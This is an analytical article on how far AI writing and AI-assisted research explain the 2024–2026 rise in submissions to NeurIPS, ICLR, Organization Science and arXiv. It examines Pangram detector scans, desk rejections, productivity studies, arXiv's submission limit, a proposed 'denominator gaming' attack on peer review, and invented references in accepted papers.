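The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 received about 970 submissions, far fewer than ICLR, but its chairs published a more detailed study. The track banned AI writing beyond copy-editing but allowed authors to use AI in the research behind a paper. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

The chairs then ran Pangram on every submission and compared the scores with those of other papers. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, publishes papers in a similar style.

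| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

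Within a single year, the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose more than threefold among position papers and more than tenfold in the datasets track. Pangram's false positives can't explain this increase unless people's own writing changed greatly in that year. The FAccT papers from 2022 serve as a control because they predate ChatGPT.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The NeurIPS papers were submissions, but the FAccT papers had all been accepted, so reviewers may already have rejected some AI-written ones. NeurIPS received nearly 700 position papers in 2025, the track's first year, so the 536 that the chairs scanned probably leave out some that authors withdrew or organisers rejected early. If many of those were AI-written, the true rise was smaller.

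Position papers are also a poor guide to conferences as a whole, because an LLM can write one without running an experiment. The datasets track is probably closer to an ordinary machine-learning conference. Only 2.1% of its 2026 papers scored 100%, close to the 1% at ICLR eight months earlier, but 43.7% scored at least 50%, compared with about a tenth at ICLR. Changes to Pangram between the two scans may explain part of this difference, although the track's own rise from 5.6% to 43.7% doesn't depend on the comparison with ICLR.

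(The chairs also cite a figure of 1% for *accepted* ICLR 2026 papers. It probably comes from the same scan as the 199, which covered submissions.)

#### Smaller windows, lower scores

The chairs worried that a window of 300 words could be flagged because of a few AI sentences, so they repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words:

| Window size | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
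|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

With smaller windows, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of the papers that dropped below 90% presumably mixed human and AI passages, which larger windows had hidden. But Pangram is also less able to recognise AI text in shorter passages. The chairs checked this with ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the usual windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, seven scored at least 90% and none scored 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%.

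If AI had written the whole of every paper in the 42.7%, about 30% of submissions should still have scored at least 90% with 100-word windows (0.7 × 42.7). Only 12.7% did, so lost sensitivity probably explains less than half of the fall, though this is a rough calculation based on ten papers by one LLM. The fall in perfect scores, from 28.2% to 2.2%, is much weaker evidence of how much text AI wrote, because even ChatGPT's own papers did not get a perfect score with the smaller windows.

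Window size can reverse a detector's verdict on a passage. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that deBoer wrote without AI. Pangram classified the whole essay as 100% human and a 300-word section of it as 100% AI, both with high confidence. When deBoer divided that section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified them as human. This single example doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it is a reason not to treat Pangram's stated confidence about a passage as the probability that AI wrote it.

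#### Permitted and forbidden uses

The chairs also needed to know whether Pangram could distinguish the copy-editing they allowed from the writing they didn't. They took a passage of 100 words from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 change it in several ways:

- Clearly permitted uses were proofreading and light copy-editing.
- Borderline uses included heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs, translation, and several rounds of editing by a person and an AI in turn.
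- Forbidden uses included changing the argument, writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, and writing a new passage that a person then lightly edited.

Pangram flagged the forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones, apparently not even the borderline ones. In another test, the chairs cut passages short and the LLM completed them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less.

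Ten passages are too few to support mass rejections. If Pangram flagged a quarter of all lightly edited passages, it would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found a far higher rate. When an LLM lightly refined human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. It had flagged none of the original abstracts from the earlier period. (It flagged 14.9% of the recent originals, but some of their authors may have used AI.)

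The two tests probably gave different results because they involved different kinds of editing. An LLM asked to correct grammar may leave most sentences alone, while one asked to refine an abstract may rewrite all of them. Many authors would call both polishing. The greater risk at NeurIPS was therefore that Pangram would flag people who thought they had only copy-edited. Flagging people who had not used AI, at a rate of 0.1%, would affect about one paper in the track.

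### Rejections and requests for proof

The chairs acted against 301 papers, or 31% of the track. They desk-rejected 178 (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had complied with the rule.

| Decision | Pangram score | Further grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had submitted several single-author papers, at least one with such a score, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
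| Rejected | 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 |
| Asked for proof | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the scan results. With the usual windows, about 415 papers scored at least 90%. That is more than the chairs acted against in total, so they must have used smaller windows for their decisions. With 100-word windows, 12.7% of submissions (about 123 papers) scored at least 90%, but the chairs list only 77 rejections on that ground.

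The other 46 may appear in the next two rows. If the chairs listed a paper under "None" only when it had no other mark against it, a paper scoring 95% whose author had another desk rejection would be among the 79, and the numbers would fit. The chairs may also have used a different setting for the final decisions, which their post does not specify. The figure of 123 papers, or 12.7%, appears both as the number scoring at least 90% and as the number asked for proof with scores of 80% to 90%. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

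If the decisions did use 100-word windows, about 300 more papers scored at least 50% and stayed in review. Their authors had presumably declared some use of AI. The chairs were therefore fairly cautious by their own standard, keeping as many papers with substantial AI text in review as they acted against.

High thresholds protect authors against scattered errors, because Pangram would have to be wrong about nearly every part of a paper. They do not help much if the errors are systematic. If an author had an LLM refine every paragraph, Pangram could flag nearly every part of the paper for the same reason.

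Authors whom the chairs asked for proof had until 15 June 2026 to provide an online version history of the paper, including a version from before any AI editing, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final text. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. An author who drafted in a shared document could probably do this, but one who pasted paragraphs into a chatbot and saved over the old file could not, even if they had followed the rule. The 178 rejected papers could not ordinarily be defended this way. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 succeeded.

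A critic on a machine-learning Reddit forum objected that NeurIPS had used an uncalibrated detector. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur's summary, the critic ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, while noting that this did not necessarily mean AI had written them. None of these scores would have led to rejection by itself. But a paper scoring 69% would have been rejected if its authors had said they did not use AI, so the objection is strongest for the 22 papers in that group. The critic's test provides little evidence about the papers that scored above 90%.

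### Why a high score does not show who did the research

A detector score is evidence only about a paper's wording. A paper that an LLM wrote up from a team's own experiments could score 100%, and so could a paper that a coding agent produced from a topic.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 treats AI translations and reference lists as outside the detector's intended use, and warns of errors in text taken from PDFs. Conference papers arrive as PDFs with long reference lists, and many of their authors work in a second language. Researchers can remove the references and clean up the text before scanning a paper, but they cannot tell which paragraphs were translated from another language.

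The available data suggest that much AI text comes from people who want help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used LLMs for 37% of biomedical papers in 2025 from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. The figure was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. LLM use also varied by section, with estimates of 68% for discussions and 32% for methods in passages of equal length from December 2025. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer science, with more AI text in abstracts and introductions than in sections on methods and experiments. We would expect this pattern if most authors did the work themselves and had an LLM help explain it, although AI text may also be harder to detect in technical prose.

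Disclosure statements have been little help in telling these cases apart. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed LLM use in the writing.

Asking authors about their own papers, as TMLR did in the cases that 机器之心 reported, is a more direct test. Someone who did the research and had an LLM write it up should be able to answer easily, whatever the Pangram score, while someone who submitted an agent's output without reading it probably could not, even if they had disguised the text well enough to score zero. But an editor has to read the paper before asking useful questions, so a conference with 20,000 submissions could do this for only a small fraction of them.

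## How much of the rise AI use can account for

The number of papers a detector flags as AI-written doesn't show how much of the rise in submissions AI caused. Suppose one laboratory writes five papers a year and starts having an LLM draft all of them. A detector would flag all five, but the laboratory submits no more than before. A second laboratory has a coding agent run its experiments and goes from five papers a year to eight, which it still writes itself. The detector flags none of them, although three would not exist without AI. The two laboratories' combined output rises from ten papers to thirteen because of AI, but the flagged papers account for none of the increase.

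The share of AI text in submissions therefore does not measure how much of the growth AI caused. Calculating that requires knowing how many papers authors would have submitted without AI, which nobody can observe. Every estimate relies on a guess at that number, usually based on an earlier trend or on authors who do not seem to use LLMs.

### Counting AI-written papers at ICLR

The simplest guess is that none of the AI-written papers would have existed otherwise. ICLR received 7,922 more submissions for its 2026 meeting than for 2025. Comparing that rise with the results of Pangram's scan gives very different answers depending on which papers count as AI-written:

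| Papers counted as AI-written | Number | As a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 199 | 2.5% |
| More than half AI | about 1,750 | 22% |
| All except "mostly human" | about 7,600 | 96% |

The last row includes papers in which an LLM may have rewritten only a few sections, and few people would argue that all of those are extra papers. But even the first two rows could be wrong in either direction:

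| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Authors would have written some of these papers anyway | Too high |
| ICLR 2025 already had some AI-written papers | Too high |
| Pangram flags some human text | Slightly too high |
| Pangram misses disguised text and text from unfamiliar models | Too low |
| AI sped up the research, but people wrote the paper | Too low |
| ICLR had removed some papers before the scan | Slightly too low |

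The 22% probably overstates how much of the rise came from papers that exist only because AI wrote most of the text. A team that had finished its experiments and used an LLM to write them up in English would probably have submitted the paper anyway, perhaps a few weeks later. If half of the 1,750 papers were like this, the figure falls to 11%. Adjusting for the previous year's AI-written papers lowers it less. If 2% of ICLR 2025 submissions were already more than half AI, the number of such papers rose by about 1,520, or 19% of the total rise.

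The 2.5% is more likely to be too low than too high, because people who submit a paper they did not write have a reason to disguise the text, and Pangram misses most disguised text. Pangram would also miss every paper from the second laboratory in the example above. There is no obvious limit on how many such papers there were, so neither figure is an upper limit on what AI contributed.

This method gives impossible results once AI text becomes common. In the datasets track at NeurIPS, the share of papers scoring at least 50% on Pangram rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. If the main track had the same shares, the number of such papers there would have risen by 12,200, from about 1,200 to 13,400. Total submissions rose by 9,134, so they would account for 134% of the growth.

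A result above 100% means that the number of papers with lower scores fell, in this case by about 3,100. The most likely reason is that many authors who used to write their own papers had switched to LLMs. But the calculation can't show how many of the other 9,100 AI-written papers also came from people who had switched.

### Authors' output after they start using LLMs

Another approach is to follow individual authors and see whether they post more papers once they start using LLMs. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law) between January 2018 and June 2024.

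They could not observe who used an LLM, so they inferred it from abstracts:

1. They estimated the share of AI text in each abstract with the mixture method that Liang and colleagues used, and classed a paper as LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.
2. They took the month of an author's first LLM-assisted paper as the date of adoption, and assumed that the author kept using LLMs from then on.
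3. For comparison, they used authors with no LLM-assisted paper by June 2024, and gave each of them a random adoption date.
4. They compared how the two groups' monthly output changed after those dates. They left out the month of adoption, because adopters by definition posted a paper in it.

The analysis covers only people who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, so it excludes newcomers. The estimated gains are also relative to other authors' output. If adopters' output rose by 20% while other authors' fell by 12%, the estimated gain would be 36% (1.20 ÷ 0.88).

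| Gain in papers posted | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% or 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

(The article gives 43.0% for the arXiv figure in the second row. The supplement gives 37.7%, and uses 43.0% for everyone with an East Asian name, wherever they work.)

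The gains are modest in absolute terms. In a second version of the analysis, the estimated increase on arXiv was 0.83 papers a year for authors who had averaged 2.38 in 2022.

The 89.3% figure is an estimate for biologists in Asia, so it should not be applied to machine learning. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* nevertheless gives it as the upper end of the productivity gain when explaining why submissions to ICML more than doubled. The main arXiv figure does not cover machine learning either. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded papers in five AI-related categories because that field was growing so fast that its growth could have been mistaken for an effect of LLMs. When they put those papers back in, the gain on arXiv rose to 47.6%. This is the most relevant figure for the conferences, although it may include some of the growth they were trying to exclude.

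Even a 47.6% gain in output per user would explain only a small part of one year's growth. If the share of authors using LLMs rose from 50% to 80% in a year, and each new user's output rose by 47.6%, total output would grow by about 12% (1.381 ÷ 1.238). NeurIPS submissions grew by 42% in 2026, and ICLR's by 68%. If coding agents also doubled the gain for every user during that year, output would grow by 42%, which happens to match NeurIPS's growth. The study's data end well before these agents spread, so they cannot show whether the gain doubled. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later tools to have much larger effects than the ones they measured.

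### Whether adopters would have written more anyway

Researchers who use LLMs may differ from those who do not. Someone who has just won a grant or hired two students will soon post more papers, and may also be more eager to try new tools. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their study does not establish causation.

The way they identified adopters creates another bias, which inflates the estimate. The more papers an author posts, the more chances they have of being classed as an adopter, and an author who posts none can't be classed as one. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who each post two papers a year, 20 leave research in 2023. The other 80 keep posting at the same rate, and 40 of them have an LLM polish their abstracts, which has no effect on their output. The 40 adopters still average two papers a year, but the 60 non-adopters now average 1.33 because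 20 of them have stopped. Comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute a 50% gain to the LLM. The real bias is presumably much smaller, since some adopters stop posting too.

Other errors lower the estimated effect of LLM use. Detection from abstracts misses people who used an LLM only for code or who heavily edited its text, so the study counts them as non-adopters. If their output also rose, the gap between the groups shrinks.

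It is unclear whether the gains began before authors adopted LLMs. When Kusumegi and colleagues required more AI text before counting a paper as LLM-assisted, they saw signs that authors' output had begun to rise before their first LLM-assisted paper. They infer that the stricter test missed earlier LLM use, but these authors could instead have already been speeding up when they adopted LLMs.

The difference between language groups is better evidence that LLMs had a real effect. If adopters were simply more ambitious, there would be little reason to expect a larger gain among people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues also analyzed 43 countries separately, so that fast growth in a country such as China could not produce the pattern. Gains were again higher where English is not the native language. All 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors in the study showed a gain.

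Co-authorship could have caused some of this gain, because everyone on a paper counted as an adopter if its abstract was LLM-assisted. The gain was smaller but still clear, at 25.1%, in fields where most papers have a single author. The results also held when the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors.

By 2024, LLMs therefore seem likely to have raised the output of established authors, probably by between a tenth and a half. Li and colleagues found that authors active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%. This finding is consistent with that range and does not depend on detecting LLM use, but the 41% includes the effect of ordinary career progress.

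#### What the extra papers contain

More papers need not mean more research. To look for signs of this, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the complexity of each preprint's abstract, measured by sentence and word length, with whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. This reversal persisted after the researchers accounted for each paper's field and the month it was posted. They also found it in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

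One plausible reason is that complex academic prose used to take skill and familiarity with a subject, so it was a rough sign of a careful author. Now an LLM can write it for anyone, and authors with weak results may rely on such prose more. The finding suggests that part of the measured productivity gain came from papers that reviewers rated poorly. But it concerns differences among LLM-assisted papers, so it does not show that these papers were worse on average than the others, or that the additional papers were.

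### A journal where submissions rose by 42%

The best-documented rise in submissions outside computer science is at a management journal, *Organization Science*. In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the journal's AI task force analysed all 6,957 initial submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. It ran Pangram on every abstract and checked a sample of 230 full manuscripts, where those with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high in every section.

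Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The task force describes this as a rise since ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT was already available for the last year of the earlier period. If ChatGPT raised submissions during 2023, the 42% figure understates the rise since its release.

| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Share | Average readability | Invited to revise |
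|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 58% | 0.04 | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 16% | −0.33 | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 15% | −0.61 | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 10% | −1.27 | 3.2% |

The readability column shows standard deviations from the journal's long-run average, and the most heavily AI-written abstracts were much harder to read than usual. Average readability was fairly stable from 2013 until ChatGPT's release, but by January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. The measure penalises long words and sentences. AI text was better by some other standards, as it used the passive voice less often and gave more specific details, such as numbers.

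The task force concludes that the rise in submissions is "primarily due to AI use", not to growth of the field or the journal's reputation. Its main reason is that papers scoring below 15% became less common after ChatGPT's release. Papers with higher scores offset that decline and accounted for the entire 42% increase.

This is the same reasoning that gave 134% for NeurIPS, and it has the same weakness. If the earlier period had 100 submissions, all with low scores, the later period would have 142. If the shares in the table apply, about 83 of those would have low scores and 59 would have higher ones, so low-scoring papers would have fallen by 17 and the others risen by 59. But the journal would receive the same numbers if management research had grown by 42% for reasons unrelated to AI and 42% of all authors had begun using LLMs to write their abstracts. The split by AI score therefore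 can't be used to distinguish growth caused by AI from growth that would have happened without it.

The journal invited revisions of only 3.2% of papers scoring above 70%, as the last column of the table shows. If authors had merely switched to LLMs for their prose, these papers should have done about as well as the rest, unless editors disliked the prose. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on the decision. This suggests that the difference is mostly due to who uses AI heavily. Newcomers to the journal were among the most likely to use it, and AI may have enabled some of them to submit at all.

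Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether submissions rose most where universities reward publication counts. They could not see these rewards directly, so they looked for business schools that had published more in a well-known list of journals after a ranking based on that list appeared in 2005. They matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar earlier records. After ChatGPT's release, total submissions and submissions with AI text both rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. This comparison is better evidence than the split by score because it uses total submissions and classifies schools by what they did before ChatGPT. But the result could also have occurred if those schools were already growing faster, and the task force calls its measure of incentives noisy.

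*Organization Science* is a useful comparison for machine learning in one respect, because management did not have a boom in new researchers and company laboratories on the scale that AI did. That boom is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in machine-learning submissions. A journal also has no annual deadline that attracts papers a conference has just rejected. A large rise in submissions to the journal therefore makes it more likely that LLMs increase submissions in general.

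The effect may be a different size in machine learning, however. An LLM can write much of a theoretical management paper, but it cannot interview a company's employees. In machine learning, an agent can often run the whole experiment on a computer, so AI could add more papers. The growth rates are consistent with this, but also with other explanations. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% over two years, while NeurIPS submissions rose by 96% between the 2024 and 2026 meetings. If AI caused all of the rise at *Organization Science* and had an equal effect on NeurIPS, it would explain a little under half of NeurIPS's growth.

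### arXiv's doubling

arXiv covers physics and mathematics as well as computer science, so it offers a wider comparison. It also has an advantage over conference totals, since authors normally post a paper there once, however many conferences reject it. A faster cycle of resubmission cannot explain a rise in arXiv's numbers.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Average growth per year since the previous row |
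|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

These counts come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a limit on submissions. At the earlier rate of growth, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received 15,600 more than that, and this excess makes up nearly four-fifths of the two-year increase.

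Submissions grew fastest in arXiv's artificial intelligence (AI) category, rising more than sixfold in those two years. The other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, though they must have averaged slightly less than that because the total including AI rose by a factor of 1.96. Gault gives the sixfold increase for all of computer science, which would be hard to reconcile with that total. Some of the AI category's growth may reflect changes in labelling. A paper on LLM agents could go under artificial intelligence, machine learning or language, and more authors may now be choosing the first.

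The growth in other categories is more informative about the cause. The number of trained researchers in mathematics and physics cannot have nearly doubled in two years. A common cause seems much more likely, and AI tools are the obvious candidate. Boboris also reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories in general, which growth in the number of researchers would not produce. But the announcement does not give the number of authors, and some of the increase could come from researchers who had not previously posted their papers.

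NeurIPS submissions grew by a factor of 1.96 between the 2024 and 2026 meetings, the same as arXiv submissions between the two Septembers. The match is partly a coincidence, but it reduces the need to explain the recent growth at NeurIPS by a boom specific to machine learning. Earlier trends suggest that NeurIPS would otherwise have received 8,200 to 10,500 fewer submissions in 2026. That difference is 55% to 70% of the two-year rise, and it is a reasonable upper estimate of what AI use added after 2024, provided the field would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The true share could be lower if the popularity of AI drew people into the field faster than before, or if authors sent each paper to more conferences.

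### The two-paper limit

arXiv's limit of two papers per person per calendar month took effect on 1 October 2026. Boboris calls it a stopgap, needed because AI has weakened the old practical limit on how fast people can write papers, while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice looks like for authors who use AI. September's submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

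arXiv does not blame AI only for bad papers. Boboris writes that AI tools help drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier, which is close to Avasthi's view. But the announcement also says, as Gault reports, that many submissions fail arXiv's standards, and it complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies that authors have divided into several papers, and dense AI-written ones.

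Rejections give some idea of how common such papers are. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* reported early in 2026 that arXiv's monthly rejections had increased fivefold, to more than 2,400, while submissions had risen by over 50%. That is about 1,900 more rejections a month. If submissions started from around 20,000 a month, they had grown by at least 10,000, so moderators accepted most of the additional papers.

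That does not mean the papers were sound, since moderators do not review them in full. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes the physicist Paul Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv and co-wrote the *Science* study, as saying that moderators often cannot recognise low-quality AI papers from the abstract, or even from skimming the text. It also reports that in May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they did not check an LLM's output, such as invented references.

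Avasthi wants arXiv to act only against the few authors causing the strain, and says the limit also affects others. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, and so does a student posting the chapters of a thesis. A rejected paper still counts toward the limit of two, which may discourage authors from submitting anything a moderator might dislike. Avasthi adds that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting the limit.

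The limit may also be ineffective, because it applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), who believes AI accounts for most of the growth, expects large collaborations to have different members upload papers. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of dubious papers, could do the same.

The limit should affect few authors who post at ordinary rates, since it allows 24 papers a year, ten times the 2022 average for the established arXiv authors in Kusumegi and colleagues' sample. If a small group posting far more than that had caused most of the doubling, submissions should have dropped sharply in October. Instead they reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Adjusted for October's extra day, submissions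 rose by only 1% from September, less than the recent trend of nearly 3% a month. The limit may have held back some papers, and some heavy submitters may have had co-authors submit theirs. But a single month without a fall is more consistent with growth spread across many authors, each posting one or two papers, than with growth driven by a few heavy submitters.

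## Whether the added papers are worse

A steady acceptance rate is almost no evidence of the quality of the papers a conference receives. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of its submissions in 2024 and 25.7% in 2026, and the figures might have been much the same if every added paper had been worthless. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard deviation of acceptance rates between 2021 and 2025 was 0.5 percentage points at NeurIPS, 0.6 at ACL, 1.3 at both CVPR and ICLR, 2.8 at ICML and 3.2 at AAAI.

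Suppose a conference receives N serious papers and M worthless ones, and accepts a fixed share r of the total. If it rejects every worthless paper, all of its r(N + M) acceptances go to serious papers, whose acceptance rate becomes:

r(N + M) ÷ N = r(1 + M/N)

If a conference accepts a fixed 25% of submissions, adding 5,000 worthless papers to 20,000 serious ones raises the number accepted from 5,000 to 6,250. If all the worthless papers are rejected, a serious paper's chance of acceptance rises from 25% to 31.25%, but the published acceptance rate stays at 25%. It would also be 25% if the added papers were as good as the rest.

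| What the committee does | Worthless papers accepted | Serious papers accepted | Rate for serious papers | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 25% of all papers, none of them worthless | 0 | 6,250 | 31.25% | 25% |
| Accepts 25% of all papers, including 5% of the worthless ones | 250 | 6,000 | 30% | 25% |
| Accepts 5,000 papers, as it did before the worthless ones arrived | 0 | 5,000 | 25% | 20% |

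A falling acceptance rate is not much more informative. ICLR's fell from 31.9% to 27.4% in 2026. The added papers may have been weaker, or the papers may have been as good as before and the committee did not want the conference to grow by two thirds.

### Denominator gaming

Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker could deliberately exploit this arithmetic by having AI agents write and submit thousands of poor papers, expecting reviewers to reject them all. The extra submissions would raise the number of papers the conference accepts, and so improve the odds of the few real papers the attacker wants published. Shan and colleagues call this "denominator gaming" because the number of submissions is the denominator of the acceptance rate.

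The argument assumes that the committee holds its acceptance rate steady however many papers arrive, that reviewers reject nearly all of the fake papers, and that the fakes survive desk rejection and so count as submissions. To test whether the attack is technically possible, Shan and colleagues had an existing AI system write one paper and an automated program open an OpenReview account and submit it. They promptly withdrew the paper. They estimate that generating a paper can cost as little as $2.33, and submitting it less than a dollar more.

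At those prices, 5,000 fake papers would cost about $17,000. A laboratory with ten real papers at the conference would raise its expected acceptances from 2.5 to 3.1, so each additional acceptance would cost around $27,000. Its competitors would get nearly all of the 1,250 extra places. Submitting poor papers in the hope that some get in would be far cheaper. At the 5% chance of acceptance in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, one expected acceptance would cost less than $70, and even at 0.5% it would cost under $700.

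Shan and colleagues reply that an attacker could concentrate on one subfield. Adding 100 fakes to a topic with 400 real papers would cost only a few hundred dollars and affect that topic as much as 5,000 fakes would affect the whole conference. But the attack works only if the committee keeps the acceptance rate steady within each topic. The NeurIPS chairs described judging borderline papers case by case, so a topic full of poor papers could end up with a low acceptance rate. Shan and colleagues also suggest that fake authors could join the reviewer pool and mark down rival papers. That seems a more serious danger, since it would work whatever the committee did about acceptance rates.

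They don't claim such attacks are inevitable, and they present no confirmed case. The "emerging signs" they describe are detector scores and review scores, which would look the same if people were submitting weak AI papers for ordinary reasons.

### Detector scores of accepted and rejected papers

Shan and colleagues ran an open detector, ai-text-detector-v1.01, on the abstracts of papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. A higher score means AI involvement is more likely.

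| Average score | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, accepted | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 | – |
| NeurIPS, not accepted | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.48 | – |
| ICLR, accepted | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ICLR, not accepted | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Before ChatGPT, accepted papers scored about the same for AI text as the others, or slightly higher. Since 2024, papers that the conferences did not accept have scored higher than accepted ones every year, which suggests that AI text is now somewhat more common in weaker papers. But the gap is small. It was 0.06 at ICLR 2025, while the average for accepted papers had risen by 0.27 in two years. LLM use evidently spread almost as fast among good papers as among weak ones.

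The AI-text detector's scores for ICLR papers barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although submissions rose by 68%. If poor AI-written papers had caused most of that rise, the average score for rejected and withdrawn papers should have jumped. But Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on the output of older LLMs often fail on text from newer ones, so the detector may have missed these papers. The flat scores therefore don't rule out an influx of AI text.

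The NeurIPS comparison has a further problem, because the public rejected papers may not be typical. At both conferences, authors are also more likely to have an LLM polish the abstract than any other part of a paper. A team writing in a second language could get a high AI-text score for its abstract and be rejected for unrelated problems with its experiments. At *Organization Science*, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer significant among papers by the same author.

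### Invented references

References are a more direct test of an author's care, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. LLMs sometimes produce convincing references to papers that don't exist. An author who looked up every reference would catch them.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. These references appear in 51 papers by one of their counts and 53 by another, or about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

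The company's software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged those it could not find or could only partly match. A staff member then checked every flag, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Shmatko and colleagues counted errors that are typical of LLMs and rare among people, such as references that combine titles and authors from several real papers. They excluded misspellings and dead links.

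Many of the cases are beyond doubt. One reference lists "John Doe and Jane Smith" as the authors, another lists "Firstname Lastname", and several have identification numbers ending in a row of Xs. A single paper contains 13 of the 100. Others are less clear. One entry names a real paper but omits two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference, mistakes a hurried person could also make. In another case, the authors replied that they had meant to cite a real article by the same first author and that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference.

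The NeurIPS board told Goldman that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, give an LLM a partial description of a real paper and ask for a formatted reference. This is a fair point, but an invented reference does show that nobody checked it. GPTZero's chief executive said that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI, so the other half may be mostly human work with a careless bibliography.

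#### At ICLR

GPTZero found far more invented references among papers that had not yet been accepted. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review. The software flagged 90, and people confirmed an invented reference in 50 of those, or one in six of all the papers scanned.

Esau and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 300 papers, and they seem not to have regarded them as representative, because they expected to find only hundreds of papers with this fault in total. If the sample were representative, about 3,250 of ICLR's 19,525 submissions would have the fault. GPTZero later set out to check all 20,000 submissions, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*.

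The list of 50 also includes each paper's review score, and these averaged 3.2, below the 3.4 that Paper Copilot gives for withdrawn papers and well below the 4.0 for rejected ones. Reviewers had missed most of the invented references, so they must have disliked these papers for other reasons. Still, four of the 50 scored 6 or more, above the average for accepted papers, and two of those scored 8. An invented reference seems to be a fairly good but not reliable sign of a weak paper. The comparison would mean less if GPTZero had picked out papers that already looked suspicious.

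#### The baseline before LLMs

A rate of 1.1% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of papers had untraceable references before ChatGPT. Shmatko and colleagues give no figures for earlier years.

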